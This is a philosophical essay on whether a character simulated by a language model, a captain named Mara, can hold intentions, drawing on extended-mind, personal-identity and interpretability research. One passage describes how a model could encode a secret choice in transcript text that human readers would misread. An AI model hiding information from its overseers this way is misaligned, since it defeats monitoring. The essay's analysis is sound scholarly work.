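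The merchant's offer of a small fee for waiting until ten lets us distinguish the two possibilities, because it changes Mara's reasons without changing her earlier decision. If the log entry makes her stick to dawn, the model is treating that decision as a decision. If she switches as readily as a captain whose log has no such entry, the model is reopening the question, and the objection succeeds for that model and that story. Knowing how transformers work is not enough to predict which will happen.

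### Human memory

People also rebuild much of what they remember. They fill gaps with general knowledge and things they heard later, and can feel sure of details that never happened, but we still say that they remember. A human captain doesn't hold her plan in mind while she sleeps, either, and something brings it back in the morning.

Sen Sharma and colleagues cite competing psychological models of how people maintain goals. In some, people retrieve a goal from memory when they need it, and in others the goal stays active until they achieve it. They also mention software agents, built on beliefs, desires and intentions, that consult a stored plan at every cycle. They think the state they found in the coding model counts as a goal if retrieval is enough, but not if a goal must be a single state that the system maintains throughout. The stricter standard might also imply that the sleeping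 captain has no goal. *LiveMem* (2026) calls the way language models ordinarily work "reconstructive inference", because the model rebuilds its working state from explicit records of the past.

The model differs from a person in where a decision is stored. While a human captain sleeps, her brain keeps the trace that formed when she made the decision, even if she told no one. After a server has deleted Mara's cache, only the transcript is left, and whoever controls the program can read or rewrite it. One advantage of the model is that it computes the same activations from the same text every time, apart from rounding, while people's memories tend to change as they recall and retell them. The greatest difference is in unwritten choices. A human captain can silently pick noon for no particular reason and still remember it in the morning.

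### What a random choice leaves behind

If the network computes an hour within a forward pass, it will compute the same hour again from the same text. A randomly sampled hour lasts only while its token stays in the transcript.

Suppose the story so far makes dawn and noon equally likely times for the ship to leave. If the program draws "dawn", that word adds one bit of information that the text did not contain. If someone then deletes the word, the odds return to even, and nothing in the network records that the ship was going to leave at dawn. But if the transcript mentions that the tide is high enough only at dawn, the network can arrive at dawn again after any number of deletions. The tide may fully explain that stable answer, so the answer is no evidence that Mara decided anything. A decision matters most when the reasons are evenly balanced, and in those cases Mara depends on what the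 sampled tokens have preserved. If the object in a game of twenty questions changes when the response is regenerated, neither the text nor any earlier token had fixed it.

Random sampling does not by itself rule out lasting intentions. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* imagines someone who lists possible activities, gives each a probability (50% for eating a pizza, 10% for a walk), and commits to doing whatever a random sampler selects. If it selects the walk and she goes, the person who walks is still the person who wrote the list. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a random choice can't be one's own, including the philosopher Jonathan Birch, whom the essay criticises. However, it works only because she knows what the sampler selected, and Mara's equivalent of that knowledge is a token in the transcript.

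A token can record a choice without naming it. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could record its secret object in the visible dialogue in an encoded form. Levy and colleagues show how this might work with a program that computes the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14. The program could add ten to each number when writing it and subtract ten when reading it. Someone looking at 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 would misread the record, but the program would continue correctly. Similarly, sampling might make Mara say "My mind is made up" where she could have said "I have decided", and the network might later treat the first wording as a sign of dawn and the second as a sign of noon. Her choice would then be in the transcript, though no reader could find it there. One could test for this by swapping the two phrases and seeing whether the hour she names changes.

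## The view that the transcript carries the intention forward

Some people deny that Mara has intentions because only the text lasts. They assume that a text can't be an intention, but one can reject that assumption and still accept their account of how the network works. Suppose Mara's log contains the entry "The ship sails at dawn," the network processes it before producing each of her words, and her actions follow from it. Used in this way, the entry might be her intention, as a trace in the brain might be a human captain's. The best argument for this view starts from a paper about belief published long before today's chatbots.

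### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, compare two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere and writes down what he learns. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory, ready for use. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the information was there and just as ready for use.

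Clark and Chalmers think it adds "one step too many" to say that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook and finds out where the museum is when he looks. Nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory, and Otto relies on his notebook as constantly as she relies on her memory. They also imagine a twin who is physically identical to Otto but whose notebook gives the address as 51st Street. The twin walks to 51st Street, so the difference between the notebooks alone explains why he and Otto believe and do different things.

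The obvious differences between Otto and Inga do not seem to matter much. Someone could steal Otto's notebook, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain. Otto takes longer to look things up, but Inga would still have beliefs if she had poor access to her own memory.

Clark and Chalmers don't count every record as part of someone's mind. Otto rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it is relevant, can easily get at the information in it, and automatically accepts what he finds. The information is also there because he consciously accepted it at some earlier time. Clark and Chalmers regard the first three conditions as crucial and are unsure about the fourth.

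Mara's log entry meets the first two conditions better than Otto's notebook does. Otto can leave home without his notebook, but the network cannot compute any of Mara's words without processing the transcript. The entry may still not affect her words, since attention may give it almost no weight. Whether the network treats the entry as true also depends on the story, and it should not do so if Mara is known for keeping a false log.

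The fourth condition is harder to meet. Otto learned the address before he wrote it down. Unless Mara worked out her plan in hidden reasoning, she may not have settled on an hour until sampling produced the word "dawn", in which case the entry does not record an earlier decision. A defender can reply that writing the entry was the decision, as when someone makes up her mind by signing a contract. This reply implies, oddly, that the entry could not misreport Mara's plan, because there was no earlier plan. If sampling had drawn "noon", which had a probability of only 15%, her plan would have been to sail at noon, whereas Otto would have got a fact wrong if he had written "51st Street" by mistake.

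Clark and Chalmers are mainly concerned with beliefs, but their argument extends naturally to intentions. They hold that information counts as a belief because of the role it plays, and Bratman also describes intentions by their roles. Many people who intend to see the dentist in March couldn't name the day without looking in their diary, but we would still say they plan to go on that day.

Critics of the extended mind object that ink marks have meaning only because people give it to them, and that Otto's brain still controls when he opens the notebook and what he does next. The objection about control is more troubling for Mara than for Otto, because Otto would still be a man with wishes and habits if he lost his notebook, whereas removing the transcript would leave no Mara, only a network that could produce the mate's lines as easily as hers. Clark and Chalmers regard Otto himself as a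 combination of a living body and a notebook. A defender of the transcript view would have to regard Mara as a combination of a transcript and whatever network is running on it, and then explain how it remains the same captain from evening to morning.

### One captain from evening to morning

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) applies the philosopher Derek Parfit's account of personal identity, which doesn't require a persisting body or soul, to simulated characters. For Parfit, two stages of a life are psychologically connected if they have direct causal links between them, such as a memory of an earlier experience, a belief that persists or an intention that is later carried out. Overlapping chains of these connections make up psychological continuity, so an old woman who has forgotten her childhood entirely can still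 be continuous with the girl she was.

If Mara sails at dawn because of what she decided in the evening, the link between her decision and her sailing is one of these connections. Parfit also thought that what matters in survival does not depend on the connections having their normal cause, so he would not rule out a transcript just because it is an unusual cause. But the argument cannot show that the log entry was an intention, because Parfit's connection runs from an intention to an act and so assumes the intention exists. It does answer the objection that a plan can be Mara's only if there is already a lasting captain, since Parfit held that plans and memories are part of what makes a person last.

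In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2026) concludes that people using a chatbot are talking to a virtual entity tied to a "conversation-based memory thread". He says such entities are at least quasi-agents, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. These terms leave open whether the entities have genuine minds.

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain how Chalmers arrives at threads by ruling out the alternatives. He rules out the model itself because it is an abstract function, does not change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different conversations. He also rules out the hardware, since a company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single processor may handle many conversations at once. Chalmers calls the model as it runs on one conversation, wherever that happens, a virtual instance. Some services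 switch models partway through, for example when a question needs a reasoning model, so one conversation can involve several virtual instances. A thread is a series of virtual instances, each of which takes over the conversation from the one before. If threads are the right unit, Mara could decide to sail while one model generates her words, set sail while another does, and be the same captain throughout.

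### Birch's objection

Jonathan Birch thinks that no single interlocutor persists through a conversation with a chatbot. In a 2025 manifesto on AI consciousness, he calls the impression of talking to the same companion from one message to the next the "persisting interlocutor illusion". He argues that each step is a separate processing event, and that ten exchanges might involve ten implementations of the model in ten data centres. He says the only continuity is "a textual record of the conversation history".

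Birch compares relying on the transcript to seeing a different doctor at every appointment. If your doctor promised to write detailed transcripts so that the next doctor would count as the same person, you would reply that this isn't psychological continuity at all. Birch also considers whether each instance of the model could reconstruct the beliefs and desires that someone with that history would have. But he thinks the reconstructed beliefs and desires would still differ too much from one step to the next, partly because sampling is random.

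Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than text connects the steps. In Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, the prediction after 101 tokens draws on 64,000 connections to earlier positions (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, for 100 positions), and each connection carries 128 numbers. They add that the connections between tokens remain in mixture-of-experts models, because all tokens share the attention layers. A router in these models selects experts for each token within each layer, whereas Birch presents the models as sending a query to one of several separately trained networks.

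This reply supports the transcript view less than it first appears to. The transcript and the weights determine all those numbers, and the size of a connection doesn't show that it carries a plan. Beckmann and Butlin also use the reply to argue against threads. They prefer virtual instances because a different model has to process the conversation with its own weights. If they are right, a surviving log entry would not be enough for Mara's plan to outlast a change of model.

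In reply to the comparison with doctors, Keeling and Street point out that two runs of the same model are more like two doctors with identical memories and dispositions, and the second doctor would plausibly be continuous with the first. The essay *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"* explains the absurdity of the doctor's promise differently. A doctor has a brain and a rich mental life, which are much better grounds for her identity than any notes. A chatbot has nothing comparable, so it has no better grounds for its identity than the transcript. The essay still agrees with Birch that users are mostly wrong about the lasting selves they think they are talking to.

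Keeling and Street's main answer to Birch is that he should look for the character in the conversation between user and model, where it emerges. They argue that a character can therefore continue even when several models take turns producing it. They compare this to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that a series of men inherit. On their view, the content of the character's mental states must carry over, and each new model must be able to act on it. They argue separately that such a character has mental states at all, based on how well those states predict the conversation.

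Birch is right that a transcript doesn't turn one doctor into another. But his example also shows that a plan can survive a change of planner. If the first doctor's notes prescribe six weeks of treatment, the second doctor can continue the treatment without reconsidering it, and the plan becomes her intention once she adopts it. Birch's point about randomness also applies less to a written plan than to a character's whole mental life. Once "dawn" is in the log, later sampling may change Mara's mood or her choice of words, but not the entry. So even if Birch is right about companions, each new instance could adopt Mara's plan. The remaining dispute is whether the plan is then still hers or only resembles the old one.

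### Intending as telling a story

Some philosophers think that storytelling is part of human intention too. In *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, Hinchman asks how a decision made in the evening can make it rational to act in the morning, even if the person would change her mind if she reconsidered. Hinchman answers that intending is like telling oneself a story. The self who decides tells the story, the self who acts is a character in it, and the audience is a still later self who looks back when the plan is over.

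To intend to sail, Mara must expect her later self to still find the story believable. She must expect not to look back and wonder how she could have trusted such a plan, though she need not expect the voyage to go well. Hinchman uses this condition to explain why people in Kavka's toxin puzzle can't form the intention to drink the toxin. They can already see that they would feel foolish for having drunk it.

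The philosopher David Velleman gives an example of how a story can guide action. A smoker who is trying to quit goes to a party and imagines being a nonsmoker. Lighting up would no longer fit the part, so the smoker has a motive not to, despite the craving. Hinchman adds that the person must be able to feel motivated by the story. For example, an actor who has just eaten a large lunch may struggle to play a starving peasant.

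Hinchman also compares following through on an intention to trusting someone. If a friend leads you by the arm, you don't check the route at each step, but you would stop if you saw signs that she was lost. Similarly, a person can act on an earlier decision without deliberating again, while staying ready to drop it if their earlier self turns out to be untrustworthy.

If Hinchman is right, being a character in a story one has told is part of how people intend things, so it can't by itself disqualify Mara from having intentions. As with trust, a network could continue from her log entry without deciding again, unless something in the story gave a reason to doubt the entry.

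However, believability in Hinchman's sense differs from a high next-token probability. It depends on whether the agent could later stand by having followed the plan, while the network's probabilities depend on what usually comes next in similar texts. In fiction, captains often change course at the last moment because it makes a better plot. The conventions of fiction could therefore lead Mara away from her plan as easily as keep her to it. Hinchman's account also relies on emotions that the agent expects to feel later, and it is unclear what would correspond to them in Mara. But Hinchman allows that other beings might keep their intentions stable in some other way.

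### Agents that keep their plans in files

In an ordinary chat, Mara's log entry is one passage among many. Programmers can give plans a more regular role by building language agents, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call them in *AI Wellbeing*. These combine a language model with files that record the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary sentences. The surrounding program determines how the model uses the files.

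Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023 using GPT-3.5. Each inhabitant starts with a written backstory covering their job, relationships and goals. The program records what they observe in a file called the memory stream. Because the file grows long, the model rates memories for importance and selects the relevant ones. It then draws general conclusions from them and writes a detailed plan for the day. The plan goes into the same file and shapes what the inhabitant does, though the model can revise it in response to events.

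One agent's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, the agent met every resident, invited them all, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers to prepare the party. They argue that without this goal it would be hard to explain what the conversations had in common. They identify an agent's beliefs and desires with sentences in its memory stream, because the program gives those sentences the right effects. The written plan is a natural candidate for an intention for the same reason.

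Perrier and Bennett object that an external memory only adds text to the next prompt. This applies here, but Otto's notebook also only adds something to what he sees. It matters more whether the text regularly guides the agent. A separate file can help because the program can make the model consult it at set times. But unlike with a complete transcript, the program may fail to select the plan when it is relevant, and the agent then acts without it, as Otto would if he had left his notebook at home.

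The party is good evidence that a written goal can lead an agent to find ways to achieve it over many separate calls to the model. It is weaker evidence of commitment, since nothing in the example shows the agent passing up a slightly better option because it had already decided.

### Testing Mara's log entry

In the first version of Mara's story, her log entry is still in the transcript when the sailor asks about tomorrow.

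The entry does best on persistence. Its words last from evening to morning, and you can check that Mara's conduct depends on them by deleting the entry and running the story again. Bratman also expects an intention to be updated, so that at dawn Mara intends to sail *now*. The entry itself doesn't change, just as a paper diary's wouldn't, but together with a later sentence about the sunrise it gives the network enough information to make this update.

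The entry settles the question only if Mara treats the hour as decided. If she weighs dawn against noon again in every scene, the entry only records an opinion she once held.

To see whether the entry constrains Mara's other choices, suppose nobody has mentioned the voyage for fifty turns and the harbour master invites her to breakfast on shore. Otto would have to realise that his notebook was relevant before he opened it. The network doesn't need that step, because it can draw on the entry for every token of Mara's reply. If she accepts and means to go, the plan has failed to rule out a conflicting one. But she might accept to keep the voyage secret, so one would also have to check where she is at breakfast time.

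The test for reconsideration is again whether the entry makes her more likely to refuse the merchant's small fee. The words "We sail at dawn" don't specify how firmly she should keep to the plan, which depends on how the network has learned to continue stories about people who have made decisions.

A defender should therefore identify Mara's intention with the entry as a particular network uses it, rather than with the words alone. This creates a difficulty for threads, because if the conversation moves to a model that gives old log entries little weight, Mara no longer has the intention even though every word of the plan survives.

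### What the record leaves out

On this view, Mara has only those intentions that are in the transcript. They need not be readable by people, so a phrase that the network reliably treats as a sign of dawn is enough. Hidden reasoning also counts while it remains in the transcript, as Otto's notebook would count even if nobody else could read his handwriting. In the second version of the story, Mara loses her plan when the program removes the reasoning, as Otto would lose a belief if the page recording it fell out of his notebook.

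In the third version, Mara says that she has decided but never names an hour. If nothing else in the transcript encodes one, this view implies that she has not yet decided when to sail, though there may be other reasons to credit her with an unwritten choice. A human captain could have chosen an hour without telling anyone or writing it down.

Defenders of the view disagree about the fourth version, in which someone else typed the log entry. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe something that a tamperer had put in his notebook, but leave the question open. If only the present use of a record matters, the forged plan is as much Mara's as one she wrote herself, but not if she must also have endorsed it in the past.

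## The view that states inside the model work as intentions

A human captain can decide to sail at dawn without telling anyone, and her decision is then a state of her brain. On the transcript view, Mara can't have an unstated decision like this, because only the text counts. But the network computes many activations from the text before producing her next word, and some of these might function as an intention. Her log entry would then be a cause of her intention, not the intention itself.

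### Modelling the person behind a text

The idea goes back to Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*. People write for purposes that their texts don't always state, and Andreas describes how a collection of texts comes about in three steps:

(B, D) ~ p_agent

I ~ p_intention(· | B, D)

U ~ p_utterance(· | I)

A person with certain beliefs and desires forms an intention to communicate something and then writes a text. A language model's training data contain only the text, but the writer's beliefs, desires and intention help to predict how it continues, so training may lead the network to represent them. For example, if a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a good prediction depends on what else someone with that odd belief would think.

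Andreas claims that language models sometimes infer rough, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's author, and of other people the text mentions. He also claims that these representations affect the words the models generate in the way that a person's own beliefs, desires and intentions affect what she says.

To illustrate both claims, Andreas invented an encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe a different set, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article is a list of ten statements by a single author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without labelling the authors. A simple classifier could then identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas started the network in the average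 state for the first kind of author, 89% of its output fitted that kind. The network as a whole had no consistent set of beliefs, since its articles contradicted one another. Andreas concludes that beliefs exist only for the individual agents a model is simulating. If so, any beliefs the model represents when simulating Mara would be hers.

Andreas also draws on experiments by others. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million product reviews and found a single neuron that tracked whether a review was favourable. Holding the neuron at its highest or lowest value made the network write praise or complaints. Li and colleagues edited a model's representation of a beaker in a laboratory procedure to mark the beaker as empty. The model then never generated an instruction to empty it.

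The encyclopedia and review experiments are weaker evidence about Mara than they seem, because both used LSTMs, an older kind of network that, unlike a transformer, passes a hidden state directly from each token to the next. Li and colleagues did use transformers, but whether a beaker is empty is something a model would represent as a belief, not an intention. Andreas cites Bratman but requires less of an intention than he does. In Andreas's account, beliefs and desires lead to an intention, which leads to an utterance, but the intention doesn't have to last or resist reconsideration. Andreas also says the representations found so far cover only narrow parts of what a real agent would need.

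### Five marks of an intention

The philosopher Iwan Williams compares states of this kind with human intentions in his preprint *Intention-like representations in language models?* He calls the result mixed in the abstract, which is on his PhilPeople page. He explains the argument at length in the *Iwan Williams* episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, starting from five features that philosophers associate with intentions.

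An intention has a directive function, which means the world is supposed to change to match it. If you intend to put beer in the fridge, the fridge is supposed to end up with beer in it, whereas a belief that there is beer in the fridge is supposed to fit what is already there. Intentions can be about the near or distant future, from clicking one's fingers now to retiring in one's seventies. They also vary in how abstract they are. A dancer may intend an exact sequence of movements, while someone who intends to get a well-paid job leaves open which job and when.

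The other two marks, commitment and planning, come mostly from Bratman and largely overlap with the four tests for Mara. Directive function is more basic, because a state that only predicted a dawn departure could not pass the tests.

Williams doesn't offer the marks as a definition. A state might have only some of them, and Williams thinks it may be more informative to say which ones than to insist on a yes-or-no answer.

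### Function vectors

One of Williams's two candidates comes from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023). They gave models lists of word pairs, such as words with their opposites, followed by a single word to pair. A model that has processed "rich, poor" and "young, old" will usually follow "up" with "down". Todd and colleagues wanted to know what represents this task inside the network.

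They looked at attention heads, the units within each layer that carry information from one token to another. First they recorded every head's average output over many correct lists for a task. Then they shuffled the pairs, so that the lists no longer showed any pattern and the model was less likely to answer correctly. While the model processed a shuffled list, they overwrote one head's output with its average from the correct lists and measured how much this helped:

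effect of head a = P(right answer | shuffled list, output of a replaced) − P(right answer | shuffled list)

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the function vector for a task is the sum of ten attention heads' average outputs on that task. These are the ten heads with the largest average effect across tasks.

To test the vectors, Todd and colleagues gave the model a word with no examples and added a vector to its activations about a third of the way through the network. They counted only questions that the model could answer after ten examples. Across six tasks, including opposites, capital cities and French translations, the vectors raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%. For the largest model they tried, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. Given a sentence that began "When I think of the word"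 and went on to ask what the word usually means, GPT-J produced the word's opposite 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it.

A function vector triggers a task, such as finding a word's opposite, without performing it. Its effect drops sharply when researchers add it in the late layers, which suggests that the layers after it perform the task.

This is a difficulty for the view that only words can function as intentions. The model produced an opposite because of a state the researchers had put into it, though nothing in the sentence called for one. However, they added the vector again at every new token, so the state persisted because of them. In ordinary use, the ten heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples, so the network assembles the vector from text that is still in the prompt. If Mara's plan works like this, her log entry keeps producing the state that guides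 her, and deleting the entry would remove the state.

### Output features

Williams's other candidate comes from work on Claude that Anthropic published in 2025. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, summarise the method, called circuit tracing. Researchers replace parts of the model with simpler components and train these to give the same outputs with far fewer active units. These units, called features, are easier to interpret, and researchers can trace how one affects another. The features belong to a simplified copy, so they are evidence about Claude only to the extent that the copy behaves like the original.

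Many features respond to something in the input, such as a word that refers to a man. An output feature instead makes a particular output more likely. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, for example, an output feature for a word that could end the second line is active before Claude begins that line.

### How the candidates compare with intentions

Both candidates do well on abstraction. The function vector for opposites isn't tied to any one word, much as an intention to get a well-paid job isn't tied to any one employer. But the vectors may be less general than the first results suggested. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and from multiple-choice questions. The two vectors were nearly orthogonal, meaning they pointed in almost unrelated directions. Opiełka and colleagues also found other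 vectors, also built from the outputs of attention heads, that represent a concept more stably across formats. If a state led Mara to sail at dawn in a story, but not when the same story appeared as a list of choices, it would be a rather narrow intention.

Williams also finds the case for distance in time fairly strong. Friedman and Duede say the evidence extends at least ten tokens ahead, which they take to suggest that longer distances are possible. Ten tokens is less than a sentence, and Mara may have to keep her intention through fifty turns of conversation before dawn. But the time that passes in a story need not match the length of the text. "Forty years later, she retired" covers decades in a few tokens, while a ten-second sword fight may take a thousand. An intention that lasts all night in the story may therefore need to last only until the next sentence in the network.

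The evidence of planning is better for output features than for function vectors, mainly because Todd and colleagues weren't looking for relations between vectors. Anthropic's researchers traced a connection from a feature for producing a rhyme to features for particular rhyming words, which Williams compares to choosing means for an end. The chosen word also affects the words that lead up to it, as Mara's plan to sail affects what she does the evening before. Friedman and Duede add that the constraints among these states are only partly like those among human intentions, because one state doesn't fully exclude another. Williams finds the candidates least like intentions when it comes to commitment, since features for rival outcomes can be active and influential at the same time.

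Whether a state inside the model has a directive function depends on what "function" means. In the weaker sense, the state only has to play a part in producing behaviour. Function vectors seem to meet this condition, because adding one changes what the model does. In the stronger sense, the state must also exist *because* it plays that part. Pumping blood is the heart's function in the stronger sense, because pumping helped our ancestors survive and so explains why we have hearts.

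A state that steers generated text might have developed in pretraining because it improved predictions of existing texts, in which case the steering is a side effect. Some later training rewards the model for text it has generated, so a state can develop there because of what it makes the model write. Williams therefore thinks the answer may differ between models. Mara's case is favourable in this respect if a chatbot produces her, because chatbots have usually had this kind of later training.

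### Describing a plan and directing it

Suppose a user pastes in a long story about Mara. The network processes all of it before the program samples the first token of the reply. A function vector or output feature that becomes active at this stage isn't yet affecting the choice of words. Williams suggests that it may describe the text, and that the same kind of state may direct behaviour once the model starts to generate. So a state that represents a dawn departure could begin as a description of Mara's plan and later help to carry it out.

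But the stage of processing can't settle the matter alone. After a server deletes the cache, the network processes Mara's own log entry again as part of a prompt, but this would hardly turn her intention into a mere description. It seems better to ask how the network uses the state when it processes later tokens, regardless of when it computed that state.

But even a state that steers later words may not be Mara's intention. Suppose the next speaker is the first mate, who has guessed her plan and complains about it to the cook. The state that represents Mara's plan now helps generate his complaint, but in the story it is part of what he believes about his captain.

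### When the story needs the captain to fail

A model may also be preparing an outcome that no character wants. Researchers who built story-writing programs before language models had to deal with this problem explicitly. *Narrative Planning* (Riedl and Young, 2014) gives the example of a story about a king, a knight and a princess that must end with the princess locked in a tower and the king dead. An ordinary planning program might have the princess kill the king and lock herself up, which reaches the required ending but would leave a reader wondering why she did either.

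Riedl and Young therefore separate the author's goal from the characters' goals. The princess doesn't intend to be locked up, and the king doesn't intend to die. He may fight the knight as hard as he can, although his death is already certain. Riedl and Young's program looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the ending while also looking for goals that would explain each character's actions, and it records those goals separately from the author's. They warn that without this separation, enemies can seem to be working together to bring about the ending.

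Suppose a user asks for a tragedy in which Mara never leaves harbour. She writes in her log that she will sail at dawn. While the model generates the evening scene, one state in the network, S, represents her aim of being at sea by sunrise. Another state, F, makes it more likely that the ship will still be at anchor. S leads the model to write that Mara has the casks filled and asks about the tide, while F leads it to have the narrator mention that the cooper was drunk when he sealed the casks.

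F could have every mark on Williams's list. It directs the text towards a distant outcome, leaves open whether leaking casks or a chain across the harbour will keep the ship in, and selects suitable means. It might be more firmly settled than S. But F is not Mara's intention, because she is doing all she can to prevent the outcome it brings about. We can use the marks to tell that a state resembles an intention, but not whose intention it would be.

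Editing the two states might make it possible to tell them apart. Changing S from dawn to noon should change Mara's orders, but the ship should still fail to leave. Changing F from failure to success should get the ship to sea without changing her orders. The case for Mara's intention would be weaker if F also affected her choices, for example by making her forget to inspect the casks only because the plot required it. She would then resemble the princess who locks herself in the tower, and her intention would explain less of what she does.

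### Whose plan it is

F might not belong to the network either. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare a language model to an author who must model the characters' minds. In their example, a story opens with Linda asking David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and a base model continues it by having David write a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues think this requires modelling the intentions of Linda, David and the story's implied author. In Mara's tragedy, the implied author, who would also be a simulated figure, might intend the ship to stay in harbour.

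Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the network behind the characters has aims of its own. It might just run them, like an operating system, or it might play them to achieve its own aims. In the second case, even Mara's most determined efforts could serve a purpose that isn't hers.

They also report that models use the same internal representations for the Assistant, a chatbot's default character, as for other characters. For example, injecting a secrecy feature that is active on texts about secretive people makes the Assistant secretive. A secrecy feature that is active while Mara speaks is therefore not hers in the way a human captain's brain state is. Something has to tie it to Mara and keep it from making the mate secretive too.

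A defender can say that a state is tied to Mara if it guides her conduct and responds to the information she has. Suppose the narrator reveals that a chain now closes the harbour, but Mara hasn't heard. A state that works as her intention should stay fixed on dawn, and she should go on filling casks. The state should change when the sailor tells her about the chain. Some evidence suggests that models can keep a character's information separate in this way. Andreas gave GPT-3 a passage in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum. When the passage said that Pat had never seen the demonstration before, the model had Pat wrongly predict that the ball would land first, and then explained the mistake. But this is a single example, and it doesn't show which activations produced the text.

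The defender can also question the contrast between describing and directing. A biographer who writes that Napoleon means to march on Moscow doesn't move Napoleon's troops. But Mara acts only in the text that the network generates. If the network represents her as intending to sail, and this makes her give the orders that a captain with that intention would give, the representation both describes her plan and directs her actions. This reply fits Andreas's second claim well. However, it seems to imply that a novelist's idea of what her captain intends is the captain's own intention, since that idea also determines what he does. The defender could accept this or insist that the state must work without an author who overrules it whenever the plot requires, but that requirement brings back the problem of F.

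A more modest defender would attribute the plan to the model, as Mara's author, rather than to Mara. *Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, which Williams wrote with Nina Rajcic and others, considers three kinds of intention that philosophers have required of artists. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, there is evidence that all three may arise in some generative models. But an artist's intentions concern the work. The model could intend to write a captain who fails, for example, and that wouldn't show that the captain intends anything.

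Friedman and Duede doubt that anyone can settle such questions by finding a state and comparing it with a list of marks. They give the example of accepting a claim for practical purposes without believing it, as a person might when planning for the worst. One can tell acceptance from belief by changing the person's situation and the stakes, and seeing whether they still treat the claim as true. A classifier that finds "true" in a network's activations can't distinguish the two if both would produce the same reading. Likewise, a reading of "dawn" could come from Mara's intention, the mate's suspicion or the author's plot. Friedman and Duede would combine such readings with observations of the model's behavior across many different conversations.

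## The view that intending is a stable pattern of behaviour

If we can't tell from the network's activations whose plan they represent, we can look instead at what Mara does. She has the casks filled overnight, turns down breakfast on shore, dodges the sailor's question and orders the crew to cast off at dawn. Anyone who assumed that she intended to sail at dawn could have predicted all this. On the interpretationist view, held by philosophers including Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, Mara intends to sail if attributing that intention to her is the best way to explain and predict her behaviour, however the behaviour comes about.

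### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. One can look at what it is made of (the physical stance), ask what its makers built it to do (the design stance), or treat it as a rational agent and work out what an agent with its beliefs and goals would do (the intentional stance). The essay *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* points out that the intentional stance adds nothing to our understanding of a hammer, because the design stance already explains how hammers work. But facts about layers and graphics cards hardly help a user predict a chatbot's next reply.

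Dennett argues that if Martians were smart enough to invade the Earth, they would have beliefs and desires whatever their internal structure. By the same reasoning, rebuilding the cache doesn't affect whether Mara has intentions, because it doesn't change what she does. It also doesn't matter who typed the entry in her log, as long as the transcript is the same.

Interpretationists can also separate what Mara intends from where the plot leads. In the tragedy where she never leaves harbour, they can predict her orders by assuming that she intends to sail, but not by assuming that she intends to stay. The leaking casks need a different explanation, such as what the story requires.

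Only a larger pattern of behaviour can reveal an intention, because a single act can fit more than one. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defined desire and belief in terms of each other. On his account, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. If Mara has the casks filled, she may intend to sail, or she may intend to stay and expect a siege.

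The pattern also has to be rich enough to count as an intention. People say a thermostat "wants" the room to be warm, but one reader of the essay comments that nobody expects one to make long-term plans. Another reader objects that Dennett was no behaviourist and expected a full explanation of goals to mention internal states. Whatever Dennett's own position, an interpretationist needs the intention to be the *best* explanation, so a simpler account that predicted Mara's behaviour equally well would be a serious rival.

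### Whether language models have the right dispositions

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether chatbots' behaviour is organised enough to meet this standard. They argue that producing only text does not rule this out, because a person whose whole life took place in text could still have beliefs and desires. They also think coding agents provide striking new evidence. These agents divide a task into parts, often write out a plan as a list, follow it, and try something else when a test fails. An interpretationist can naturally call the current plan an intention.

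Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications. The user sets the agent's goal, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and training may produce only shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. The first two matter less for Mara, because human sailors also take their goals from someone else and her plan only has to last until dawn. The third is more troubling. It is related to what Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious threat, which is that small changes in a prompt can greatly change what a model does.

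Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Perhaps each session produces a different agent with its own goals, so that an agent playing chess today need not share the goals of the agent that wrote poetry yesterday. This fits Mara, who belongs to only one story, but it doesn't help if she names a different hour whenever the sailor rephrases his question. Or perhaps the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says whatever serves it. The intention would then belong to the chatbot instead of Mara. They leave the question open and call for more research on whether a model's plans persist when the prompt changes.

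They expect faster progress on the rival view that mental states are internal representations, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals. Friedman and Duede reply that even perfect access may not be enough. They borrow an example from neuroscience, in which someone who studied an ostrich feather by itself would never discover that birds fly. A person has to observe flight before asking what feathers contribute to it.

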